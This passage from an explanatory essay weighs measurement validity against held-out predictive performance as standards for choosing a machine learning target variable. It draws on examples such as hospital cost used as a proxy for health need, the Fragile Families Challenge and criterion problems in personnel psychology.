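# Measurement Validity and Predictive Performance as Criteria for Choosing a Target Variable in Machine Learning

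## What a target variable is and what the two standards ask of it

In supervised machine learning, a target variable is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. A bank's model may learn to predict whether a borrower will default, a court's model whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a hospital's model how much a patient will cost next year. The people who order such models usually care about something related but unrecorded, such as creditworthiness, the risk of new crime or the need for care. Someone therefore has to choose a recorded variable to stand in for it, and researchers disagree about what makes a good choice. Some judge the variable as a measurement, by how faithfully it reflects the concept it stands in for. Others judge it by how accurately a model can predict it for cases outside the training data.

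### From patient records to a model

Some hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra attention from staff. There are far fewer places than patients, and the hospitals want the places to go to the people with the greatest health need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the models that help to fill the places often predict a patient's future medical spending.

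Supervised learning starts from past cases whose outcomes are already recorded, and the hospital has years of bills, diagnosis codes and visit records. For each past patient, the developers collect the *features*, written X, which are the facts available at the moment of prediction, such as the patient's age and one year of diagnoses, visits and bills. They also record the *target variable*, written Y, which here is the patient's total cost in the following year. The value of Y for one patient is that patient's *label*. A training algorithm then adjusts a function f, which predicts Y from X, until its predictions for these past patients are close to their labels. The hospital can then apply f to its current patients, whose costs for the next year are not yet known.

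A close fit on the training cases proves little, because a flexible enough f can memorise them. According to lecture slides from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, ISTA (2018), reporting this training error would be misleading. Developers therefore keep some past patients out of training and score f on these held-out cases. The model's *held-out performance* is how closely f's predictions match their labels.

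### The construct and the rule that stands in for it

None of the hospital's columns contains health need. Need is a *construct*, an attribute that people reason about but that no record shows directly, and it is usually written Y*. The records do contain outcomes that can be used to build a substitute, or *proxy*. Before reporting an experiment on how people choose proxies, *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) presents this arrangement as a diagram with two boxes. One box contains a rule g that produces the target from the recorded outcomes U, written Y := g(U), and the other contains the model f that predicts the target from the features.

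| Symbol | What it stands for | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X | Features | Age, and one year's diagnoses, visits and bills |
| U | Recorded outcomes | The next year's diagnoses, visits and bills |
| Y* | Construct | Health need |
| g | Rule that builds the target from U | "Add up the bills" |
| Y | Target variable, used as a proxy for Y* | Total cost in the next year |
| f | Model | A function from X to predicted cost |

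"Add up the bills" is one of many possible rules. The hospital could instead count the chronic conditions a patient is being treated for, count emergency visits, or combine all of these with weights. Each g produces a different column of labels, and so a different model.

Anyone can score f by comparing predicted cost with actual cost, since the file contains both. Scoring g would require comparing each patient's cost with that patient's need, which the file does not record. Adding more patients with the same kind of data would not help, because their need would be missing too. Guo and colleagues conclude that a machine can train and test f, but people have to judge g from knowledge of the field.

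*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same split, describing any such system as built from a measurement model, which approximates Y* from recorded information, and a prediction model, which forecasts whatever the measurement model produced. A team that never thinks about measurement has still adopted a measurement model, Y* = Y. The paper lists five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume this equation.

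The hospital could pay nurses to interview patients and score each one's need from 1 to 10. These scores would make a good target, perhaps a better one than cost, but they would still be a Y rather than need itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label that a person assigns by hand as reflecting both the hidden property and that person's habits, context and social position.

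The stand-in can also fail at more than one step. The hospital ultimately wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how the builders of models for these programmes get from that goal to a dollar figure. They assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most, and then that those patients will cost most. Either assumption can fail without the other. A patient close to death may need a great deal of care but gain little from the programme. Two equally sick patients will have different bills if one of them has trouble getting to a doctor.

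The vocabulary is unsettled. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, use "target" for the construct itself. Psychologists check a test score against an outcome they call the *criterion*, an older term that corresponds roughly to "target variable". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the gap between Y and Y* "proxy-construct mismatch", and its examples include hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care.

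### What a held-out score estimates

Suppose the hospital has n held-out patients. Patient i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ gives the penalty for each wrong guess. The *held-out error* is the average penalty:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the model predicts costs of $4,000, $10,000 and $1,000 for three patients whose true costs are $5,000, $7,000 and $1,000, it misses by $1,000, $3,000 and $0. When the penalty is the size of the miss, the held-out error is the average miss, about $1,333.

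Nobody cares about those three patients in particular. They matter as a sample, from which the hospital hopes to learn the *expected error*, the average penalty over the whole population that produces its patients:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions under which the held-out error is a sound estimate of the expected error.

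The evaluation data must be independent of the model. Training on the held-out patients breaks this condition, but there are less obvious ways to break it. A post on a Google blog describes how competitors in prediction contests see their held-out score, adjust the model, and submit again. After the first adjustment, the model depends on the held-out data, and the score can keep improving even if true performance does not.

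The cases must also be drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases. A hospital that tests its model on patients from a wealthy suburb and then uses it at an inner-city clinic has estimated the model's average performance for the wrong population.

There must also be enough held-out cases. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the held-out error rate differing from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out patients, the chance of a difference of more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3 per cent.

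This is a strong guarantee from few assumptions, which explains much of the appeal of held-out testing. But the conditions concern only X, Y, f and the sample size, not Y*. If the hospital replaced next year's medical costs with next year's parking fees as the target, the held-out error would be just as trustworthy an estimate of how well the model predicts parking fees. The hospital would like to know E[ℓ(f(X), Y*)], the expected error on need, but no held-out set contains the (X, Y*) pairs required to estimate it.

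So a claim about need requires a premise, from a source other than the score, about how cost relates to need. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance of a set of models, M(F), together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that when developers leave the premise unexamined, an algorithm can pass their evaluation because it is accurate on the proxy, yet be invalid for what they intended to predict.

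### The vocabulary of measurement

The terms for judging g come from social scientists, who have worried about unobservable quantities for much longer than computer scientists have. These terms start from a distinction between two kinds of error, which Jacobs and Wallach illustrate with height. If you measure someone many times with a ruler, the small mistakes, called *random error*, cancel out and the average settles on the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. This is *systematic error*, which varies with other attributes of the person and which averaging cannot remove. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

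*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. A patient's yearly cost is Y = T + E, where T is the stable part and E is the part due to chance, such as a fall on the ice or a large bill that arrives in January instead of December. If T and E are unrelated, reliability is Var(T) / Var(Y). When chance accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in cost between patients, the reliability of cost is 0.6. Reliability matters for both standards. If the chance part has no connection with the features, no model can explain more than 60 per cent of the variance in that target. But T may not reflect health need, since poor access to care can keep a patient's bills low year after year.

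*Content validity* is the degree to which a measure covers all the parts of the construct and nothing else. Cost is *deficient* as a measure of need because it misses the illness of people who go untreated, such as a man with severe depression who has never told a doctor, and *contaminated* because it also reflects things other than need, such as a hospital's prices or how easily a patient can get an appointment. Contamination is common outside medicine too. Coston describes a British welfare agency that used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which meant it also counted honest mistakes.

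*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a measure agrees with or predicts an accepted outcome. Goodwin (2002) lists two traditional subtypes, concurrent and predictive. For the hospital, a concurrent check would compare patients' costs with doctors' assessments from the same period, and a predictive check would test whether patients with high costs this year are admitted to intensive care the next year.

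The phrase "predictive validity" often causes confusion in machine learning because it sounds like another name for held-out performance. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish the two. Held-out performance compares f(X) with Y, the variable the model was trained to predict. Predictive validity compares the measurement with another variable that should be related to the construct but was not used to build the measure. For example, a model can predict health care costs very accurately even if those costs are a poor predictor of intensive care.

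*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measure as a measure of the construct. In the hospital, the validity of using dollars to measure need depends on the reasoning that sicker people use more care, any data that support this, and the known exceptions, such as patients who stay away because they cannot pay. Disciplines have long disagreed about whether content and criterion validity are separate from construct validity or part of it. Jacobs and Wallach treat them as part of it and stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree.

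Much of that case rests on two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. If cost reflects need, it should rise with the number of chronic conditions and with the nurses' scores. But two measures can agree because they share a flaw. Cost and number of visits would correlate well, yet both understate the need of a patient who lives two hours from the clinic, so their agreement would wrongly reassure the hospital that cost reflects need.

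*Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not track constructs it is not meant to measure. Some correlation is legitimate. Poverty makes people ill, so a good measure of need will correlate with income. Jacobs and Wallach's rule is that two measures should correlate only as much as their constructs do. If cost correlated with the generosity of patients' insurance more strongly than any plausible link between insurance and illness could explain, the hospital would have reason to suspect that its target measures insurance.

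### Two questions and four answers

A model can predict its target well even if the target was the wrong choice. In the "Oracle Test", which Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and co-authors' work on child welfare, one supposes that a model predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and then looks for the worries that remain. A model that predicted every patient's cost for next year to the dollar would still rank a very sick woman near the bottom if she were going to spend little because no clinic near her takes new patients. Prediction error is zero by assumption, so any problem lies with the target or with how the hospital uses it.

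A model can also predict badly when its target is sound. Suppose the nurses' scores capture need almost perfectly, but the hospital can afford only 300 of them. A model trained on so few labels may predict too badly to be of much use to the hospital. More labels or better features can improve that model, but they do not help the woman whom the oracle ranks last.

Held-out errors are hard to compare across targets because they come in different units, such as dollars for a model of cost and number of conditions for a model of chronic conditions. Percentage accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how common the outcome is. If one patient in a hundred dies within the year, a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 99 per cent of the time. Comparing how predictable two targets are therefore requires a scale that corrects for these differences, such as the share of variance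 explained.

Almost everyone in the debate thinks both questions matter. They disagree about which should decide the choice when the more faithful target is harder to predict, and they take four main positions.

On the performance-first view, held-out accuracy should decide the choice of target, because outsiders can check it and rivals can compete on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises this practice as splitting the data and ranking models on the test set. The validity-first view makes validity a prerequisite. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defends this view, arguing that it is hard even to assess whether a model is fair until there is reason to think it predicts what its makers say it predicts.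 On the consequences-first view, a target should be judged by the decisions it leads to, so the hospital should train on whichever variable gets places to the patients whom the programme will help most, whatever that variable measures. Others, including Guo and colleagues, favour a balance and look for a target that is both relevant to the construct and reasonably predictable. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and Saxena (2025) heard something similar from fifteen working data scientists, who weighed validity and predictability alongside simplicity, portability and the resources a target would require.

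## The case for choosing by predictive performance

People judged measures by what they predict long before machine learning, and by the 1940s many psychologists defined validity this way. An earlier definition, that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, had proved hard to apply because nobody could define an attribute such as intelligence precisely enough to check a test against it. Psychologists could, however, compute correlations. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

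### Valid for whatever it predicts

Guilford's sentence turns validity into a number. If S is a test score and Y is the criterion, the number is the correlation

r = Cov(S, Y) / (SD(S) · SD(Y))

which runs from −1 to 1. An entrance test that correlates at 0.5 with students' later college grades has a validity of 0.5 for grades, and a straight-line prediction from it explains r², or 25 per cent, of the variance in them. The same test might have a validity of 0.1 for income at forty and of zero for happiness. It has no validity in general, and the question of what it "really" measures never comes up.

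That view suited the logical positivists of the time, who wanted scientists to keep to claims that observation could verify. Bandalos thinks their influence and the novelty of the correlation coefficient explain why the view lasted through the 1950s. Guilford's own position was less strict than his slogan, and when the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea of construct validity, they listed his "factorial validity", also from 1946, among its forerunners.

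Some test makers built the scoring key from the criterion as well, a method known as *criterion keying*. *Procedure for Scoring an Interest Test* (1930) explains how this worked for the Vocational Interest Blank, on which men marked whether they would like, dislike or be indifferent to various occupations. Engineers were more likely than men in general to dislike the idea of being an advertiser (49 per cent against 29 per cent), so marking "dislike" added four points to a man's score for engineering interest. Liking "architect" added three points, since 57 per cent of engineers liked it against 42 per cent of men in general. "Artist" could change his score by only a point either way, because engineers answered that item much as other men did.

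The method did not require anyone to explain why engineers dislike advertising. Items were weighted by how well they separated engineers from other men, however relevant or silly they sounded. That is the method's great attraction for anyone who distrusts test makers' hunches. But the method assumes that the criterion is sound. It is easy to look up whether a man is an engineer, but not whether he is a good one, and psychologists came to call the search for a sound criterion the criterion problem.

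### The same standard in machine learning

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a black box that takes in x and puts out y, and describes two cultures of statisticians. One, 98 per cent of statisticians by his estimate, assumes a form for the contents of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimates its parameters. The other treats the contents as unknown, looks for any function that predicts y from x, and judges a model by its held-out performance. Breiman belonged to the second culture. He had spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant before returning to university life in 1980, and he found his colleagues' work there quite different from what his clients had paid him to do.

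Breiman objected that the first culture draws conclusions about the model, which are wrong about nature if the model represents nature poorly. He reanalysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, reduced this only to 17.4 per cent, and a model using just the two variables it ranked as most important did worse than guessing, at 22.9 per cent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomised decision trees, reached 12.3 per cent. It ranked two other variables as most important, and either one alone gave 14.3 per cent. A doctor who relied on the logistic regression would therefore have focused on the wrong variables. Breiman concluded that more accurate models tend to give more reliable information about the process behind the data.

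One of Breiman's consulting projects involved a choice of target, though he does not discuss it as one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know which of thousands of compounds were toxic. It could cheaply record each compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its molecular fragments, but it had too few chemists to work out the structures from the charts. Many toxic compounds contain halogens, the family of elements that includes chlorine. So the agency paid for a model to predict whether a compound contains chlorine, and Breiman's decision tree did this with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing toxicity with a target that a model could predict was probably sensible, but the accuracy figure does not show how many toxic compounds contain no chlorine.

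Machine learning researchers formalized the second culture's test as the *common task framework*. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace it to DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which had funded very ambitious research. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. By the late 1980s, after funding cuts and much disappointment, DARPA's staff wanted a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. They replaced the grand problems with narrow ones, each with a stated prediction target, public training data and held-out data for scoring. The format spread well beyond engineering. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running contest to predict protein structures.

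Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) wanted psychologists to adopt the same discipline. Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another when they have usually only fitted a model to the people already in their sample. With 50 people and 20 predictors unrelated to each other, each correlated at 0.1 with the outcome, a regression will on average seem to explain 45 per cent of the variance, but it explains only 2 per cent when applied to new people. With 200 people and five strong predictors, the figures are 32 and 30 per cent, so the gap depends on how much freedom the model has relative to the data. They also point out that a biased and psychologically implausible model can predict better than a more realistic one. They argue that psychologists should still put prediction first in a great many cases, and that doing so will improve explanation in the long run.

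Economists applied the idea to public policy. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2015) gave the name "prediction policy problems" to decisions that depend on forecasting an outcome rather than on knowing how to change it. In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz discuss the decision to test a patient for a heart attack. The test is worth its cost only if the patient is likely enough to be having one, so the doctor needs a good estimate of the risk but not a theory of its causes. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared doctors' decisions with predicted risk, they found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, so a policy of simply testing less would have left even more high-risk patients untested.

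### From ranking models to choosing targets

In each of these cases, somebody had chosen the target before the modelling began. A leaderboard ranks models that predict the same target. The claim that we should also choose between targets by predictive performance needs further argument.

Predictive performance can be checked publicly, without one team having to trust another. Two teams that disagree about what health need is can still agree on whose forecasts of next year's hospital admissions were closer. Keeping the test data hidden makes the results hard to fake, and even heavy reuse of test data has done less harm than one might fear. For years researchers adjusted their models to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues (2019) then collected a new set of photographs in the same way, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11 to 14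 per cent worse on it but kept the same ranking. A hospital's nurses and its finance department may disagree about whether admissions measure need better than costs do, and no comparable test can settle that question.

The advantage shrinks when the target is also open to choice. If a team tries ten targets and reports the one with the best held-out score, some of that score will be luck, because the team used the held-out data to choose. Yarkoni and Westfall call this kind of selection procedural overfitting. They cite work by Simmons and colleagues in which moderate freedom, such as choosing between two outcome variables or deciding afterwards which other variables to include, could raise the false positive rate above 60 per cent. The team can get an unbiased estimate of how predictable the chosen target is by scoring it again on cases that played no part in the choice, but this requires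 more data.

Predictive performance is also supposed to act as a check on theory. *Putting Psychology to the Test* compares psychologists with civil engineers, whose bridges fall down when their calculations are wrong. A psychologist can misunderstand p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, for an entire career without any such visible failure. Testing predictions on new cases is a way to make errors visible. *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* (2026) offers a similar rule of thumb, that a predictor that does not improve forecasts on held-out data is unlikely to matter much in practice, however significant it looked in the original sample.

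Prediction can test targets in the same way. If a hospital's doctors believe that need persists from one year to the next, this year's records should predict next year's target. If every model fails, the doctors are wrong about need, the target measures it poorly, or the features contain too little information. The hospital would not know which, but it would know that at least one of these needs fixing, which it could not learn without trying to predict the target.

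Some statisticians would go further and do without constructs. Leo, in *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that statisticians should aim mainly to predict things they can observe, and care less about estimating parameters that exist only inside their models. On this view, "health need" is at best shorthand for admissions, deaths and other events, and a model that predicts those events has left nothing out. A reader replied with the example of a biologist who dilutes a bacterial solution several times, counts what grows on a plate, and works back to the number of bacteria in the original tube. The biologist wants that number, and it is real although nobody counted it. The reply seems right about bacteria, but need is a harder case because there is no agreed way to count it, while somebody could in principle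 have counted the bacteria.

### How far ahead to look

A target nobody can predict is no help with a decision that has to be made before the outcome is known. If a model explains none of the variance in its target among held-out patients, a hospital that fills its programme from the model's ranking might as well choose patients at random, even if the target measures need accurately.

For example, a hospital that wants an early alarm for sepsis has to decide how far ahead it should predict. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and the sooner doctors treat it the better. The target could be the onset of sepsis in one hour, six hours or twenty-four. A longer lead time is more useful because it gives staff time to run tests, start antibiotics and find a bed in intensive care, but it also makes prediction harder. An hour before onset, the patient's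 pulse and blood pressure may already be changing, while a day before, there may be nothing unusual in the record.

Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 will develop sepsis. An alarm that gives one hour's notice might catch 16 of them and raise 30 false alarms, so about one alarm in three is real. An alarm that gives twenty-four hours' notice might catch 12 and raise 400 false alarms, so about one in 34 is real. These numbers are invented, but one would expect the earlier alarm to be less accurate. Nurses who answer that many false alarms will soon stop hurrying, and the extra hours of notice will then be of very little use.

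Breiman faced this trade-off in the 1970s. Officials in Los Angeles issued ozone warnings in the morning, but twelve hours' notice would have been more effective, so the EPA funded a large project to provide it. The modellers had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables and kept the last two years for testing. The final model raised too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure. He also regretted that he could not try again with the methods of 2001. A target that one generation of models cannot predict well can become predictable with the next. In intensive care, for example, Hyland and colleagues (2020) predicted circulatory failure with an accuracy of up to 90 per cent. Grote and Buchholz think the model is useful partly because its setting is narrow, with monitoring equipment that stays much the same and doctors who know what to do when they hear the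 alarm.

Performance alone is not enough to choose the lead time, however. An alarm with no lead time, which sounds when the patient is already septic, would probably have the highest accuracy, but it would be useless. Someone has to decide how valuable a warning is at each lead time, and held-out performance can then rule out the lead times at which no available model predicts well enough. The argument is therefore strong for using performance to reject targets, but not for using it to rank them.

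### Predictability as evidence about the target

The most ambitious argument for choosing by performance is that predictability is some evidence that a variable reflects a regular process. If Y had no connection with X, no function of X could predict Y in new cases better than its average does, except by luck. A good held-out score therefore means that Y depends on, or at least varies with, something stable in the records. Grote and Buchholz make a cautious version of this claim about social outcomes. They argue that when a model predicts such outcomes very accurately, it is reasonable to assume that it has found some structure, even if one should not infer that structure directly from the model. A target made up mostly of clerical errors would get a poor held-out score, and training a model is an easy way to find that out.

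Still, the regular process behind a predictable target may not be the one the target was meant to measure. A hospital's price list and a patient's distance from the clinic are both regular, for example. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, notes that one variable can contribute more to a prediction than another merely because people have recorded it with less error. The same must hold for the target. A carefully kept bill will tend to be easier to predict than a hurried clinical note, regardless of which better reflects the patient's need.

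Patterns in data can also stop holding. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's web searches. In autumn 2013, when flu was widely covered in the news, searches rose steeply and the model drastically overestimated the number of cases. The pattern in the data had been real, but it was partly a pattern in what people search for, and it held only while they had their usual reasons for searching.

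### When nothing predicts well

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 gives some reason to doubt that low predictability should count against a target, even if high predictability counts in its favour. The challenge was a common task for sociologists, based on a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities from a child's birth, with six rounds of interviews over fifteen years. Contestants had 12,942 features from which to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average and "grit" (a psychological measure of perseverance), material hardship in the household, eviction, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The last round of interviews was not yet public, so contestants could not look up the answers. Submissions came from 160 teams and ranged from conventional regressions to the machine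 learning methods of the day.

The organisers scored each model on held-out families by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every family scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grade point average and 0.03 for layoff. A score of 0.19 means that the squared error was 81 per cent of what the average would have given. Taking the square root, the typical miss shrank by only about 10 per cent, after fifteen years of interviews.

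It is tempting to conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable and make bad targets. A little algebra shows why the scores alone cannot establish that. For squared error, the expected error of any model f is the sum of two parts:

R(f) = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left-hand part is the spread of outcomes among families whose records are identical. Even the best possible model of those records, called *Bayes optimal*, could not remove it. The right-hand part is the distance between f and that best model, and it can shrink with data on more families or better algorithms. The Challenge measured only the sum of the two parts. The left-hand part depends on which features the survey recorded and how carefully the outcome was recorded, so it is not a fixed property of the outcome.

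Freiesleben and Zezulka test their general scheme, M(F) ∧ A → I, on the Challenge. M(F) is the set of scores, and I is the tempting inference that nobody will do much better. Whether the scores support this inference depends on the assumptions A, which they sort under five kinds of validity.

| Assumption | What it requires here | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The scores are sound estimates of the models' expected error | Mostly well: the answers were hidden, but the sample was small |
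| External | Results are similar for other outcomes and other data | Mixed |
| Content | The outcomes, families and metric represent "life outcomes" | Well for the choice of outcomes, less well for the choice of families |
| Consequential | The scores reflect what matters when someone acts on them | Depends on the decision |
| Auxiliary | The best models are near the optimum, and neither missing features nor the way the target was defined explains the result | In doubt |

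The small sample made the contest a poor way to pick a winner. When the organisers resampled the evaluation data, the top model for predicting grade point average changed more than half the time. But this hardly affects the claim that all the entrants did badly, since the top models and those just below them all had scores far from 1.

Other researchers have also found criminal reoffending and individual deaths hard to predict, but Zheng and Cheng (2025), who studied people in their forties, reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. Total income and employment status were still hard to predict. Someone who wanted a target for "how well off this person will be" and chose by performance alone would therefore pick hourly wages. However, hourly wages leave out the months without work, which are a large part of being badly off.

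The survey deliberately concentrated on births to unmarried parents, so its families were poorer than the American average. The children were also fifteen, a turbulent age. Low scores for predictions about them are weak evidence about how well outcomes can be predicted for middle-aged people. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, which suited researchers who wanted to find families with surprising outcomes, but a welfare agency might care about different mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a modest gain in accuracy improves decisions in some settings, while in others even high accuracy is not enough.

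The strong conclusion therefore depends on the auxiliary assumptions. With 160 teams, the Challenge probably covered the methods available in 2017. It is less clear that any of those methods could come close to the optimum, because there were three times as many features as families, and the families were divided between training, leaderboard and final evaluation. To see what the features had missed, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the children, mostly those whose grades the models had got wrong, and their families. Some survey answers were mistaken or too coarse. The questionnaire had also left out some important facts. For example, one girl did better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Other things that affected the children's grades happened only after the interviews that supplied the features.

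Only the last of these looks like unpredictability in the strong sense, and only for a forecast made at that date. A longer questionnaire could have identified the girl's supporters. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept the weaker claim that predictions of individual lives will probably stay poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people, and that simple models with a few variables will often do about as well as complex ones.

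The weaker claim is enough to rule out ranking families by their predicted risk of layoff if an agency has only these records, since a score of 0.03 is barely better than treating all families alike. The agency could then choose another target or collect better data about the same one, but it cannot decide between these options from the scores.

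## The case for choosing by measurement validity

An agency choosing between two targets needs a way to judge the targets themselves. Personnel psychologists faced the same problem with hiring tests. By the middle of the twentieth century, they had published hundreds of studies correlating these tests with some criterion of good work. The criterion was often whatever the employer already had on file, and few researchers examined it as carefully as they examined the tests. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, quotes the psychologist Wherry, who wrote in 1957, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully." She points out that a set of tests may do an organisation little good if the criterion is inappropriate, however well the tests predict it.

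People who put validity first conclude that someone has to examine the target, or criterion, before anyone bases a decision on how well a model predicts it.

### The criterion problem

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of selecting or training people. For a rifleman, this might be how well he serves over his whole career, in peace and in combat, which no file contains. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the US armed forces traditionally used recruits' training results instead. These were credible, fairly reliable and available, but they came largely from written tests. They were therefore deficient, because they left out tasks such as handling equipment, and contaminated, because they depended more on verbal ability than the job did.

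Brogden and Taylor, in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into constructing criteria. Their classification includes contamination, deficiency, and two faults that *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, calls scale unit bias and distortion. Hospital bills show both. The units are unequal because an extra $1,000 can mean a serious new illness for one patient and a routine scan for another. The total is distorted because it weights each service by its price, so a routine hip replacement counts for far more than a year of blood pressure tablets.

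According to Brogden and Taylor, contamination does the most harm when it is correlated with the predictors. To see why, suppose that P is a recruit's performance on the job and V is verbal ability, that the two are unrelated, and that each has a variance of 1. The army could use either of two criteria:

Training grade = 0.6·P + 0.8·V

Instructor's rating = 0.5·P + 0.87·E

where E is random error, also with a variance of 1. The army also has two entrance tests, one of which measures P exactly and the other V. A model that uses both tests can explain all of the variance in grades but only 25 per cent of the variance in ratings. Yet the model of grades ranks recruits by 0.6·P + 0.8·V, which correlates at only 0.6 with performance. The model of ratings, given enough data, ranks them by performance itself. An army that chose its criterion by held-out performance would choose the grades and get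 worse soldiers.

The numbers are artificial, but Gottfredson makes the same general point about noise. With a large enough sample, a less reliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a more reliable one, provided both measure the same kind of performance. The predictions are closer to the average, but the applicants keep their order. Random error therefore lowers a held-out score but does little damage to the ranking, whereas contamination that the features can predict raises the score and distorts the ranking badly. This is probably the best argument against choosing targets by performance alone, though it is weaker for a team with few cases, because noise can then make the model worse too.

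The armed forces later developed hands-on tests of job performance. Among Marine Corps riflemen, a general aptitude score correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. A team that chose the most predictable of these targets would select riflemen for their land navigation. Some of the difference was noise, as the reliability of the scores was 0.73 for navigation, 0.45 for live fire and 0.25 for grenades. But the designers of the total score gave live fire a quarter of the weight, more than any other task. They had to base that weight on what riflemen are needed to do, because they could not have derived it from the correlations.

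In civilian jobs the usual criterion is a supervisor's rating. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. If knowing the score raises the rating, the test will appear to predict good decisions whether or not it does. Supervisors' ratings also depend on how much they like the employee, what they expected of them, and whether they share the employee's ethnicity.

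*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in job performance ratings is due to the person being rated. Much of the rest comes from the raters, some of whom are harsher than others. A test that correlates at 0.2 with ratings explains 4 per cent of their variance. If only 25 per cent of the variance is due to the employees, that is 16 per cent of what any test of applicants could explain. Foster and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting performance from predicting ratings. An employer could predict held-out ratings better by recording how lenient each boss is, but it would learn nothing more about the applicants unless it used that information to correct the ratings.

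Foster and colleagues' figure of 25 per cent is open to question. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which combined 132 samples, found an average correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same person. If that correlation is read as a reliability, 65 per cent of the variance would be common to both supervisors, more than twice Foster and colleagues' figure. Some of the gap may come from how each method treats harsh and lenient raters. But even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings are valid, because two supervisors can share a prejudice. *E pluribus unum*, a reply to Foster and colleagues, recommends that employers stop relying on supervisors alone and measure performance by several methods.

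### A construct and its network of laws

Several criteria are better than one, but each still needs checking against something. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wanted to escape the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to a more ultimate one. In one of their examples, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's opinion as the standard for judging the test.

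Their alternative starts with the construct itself. The researcher writes down the laws that it is supposed to obey. Some laws connect it to things people can observe and others connect it to further constructs. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole system a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law, and at least some of its laws must involve observations. A small network for health need might contain these laws:

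- People with more illnesses, or more severe ones, have greater need.
- Greater need makes an emergency admission more likely.
- Losing health insurance does not, by itself, make anybody less ill.

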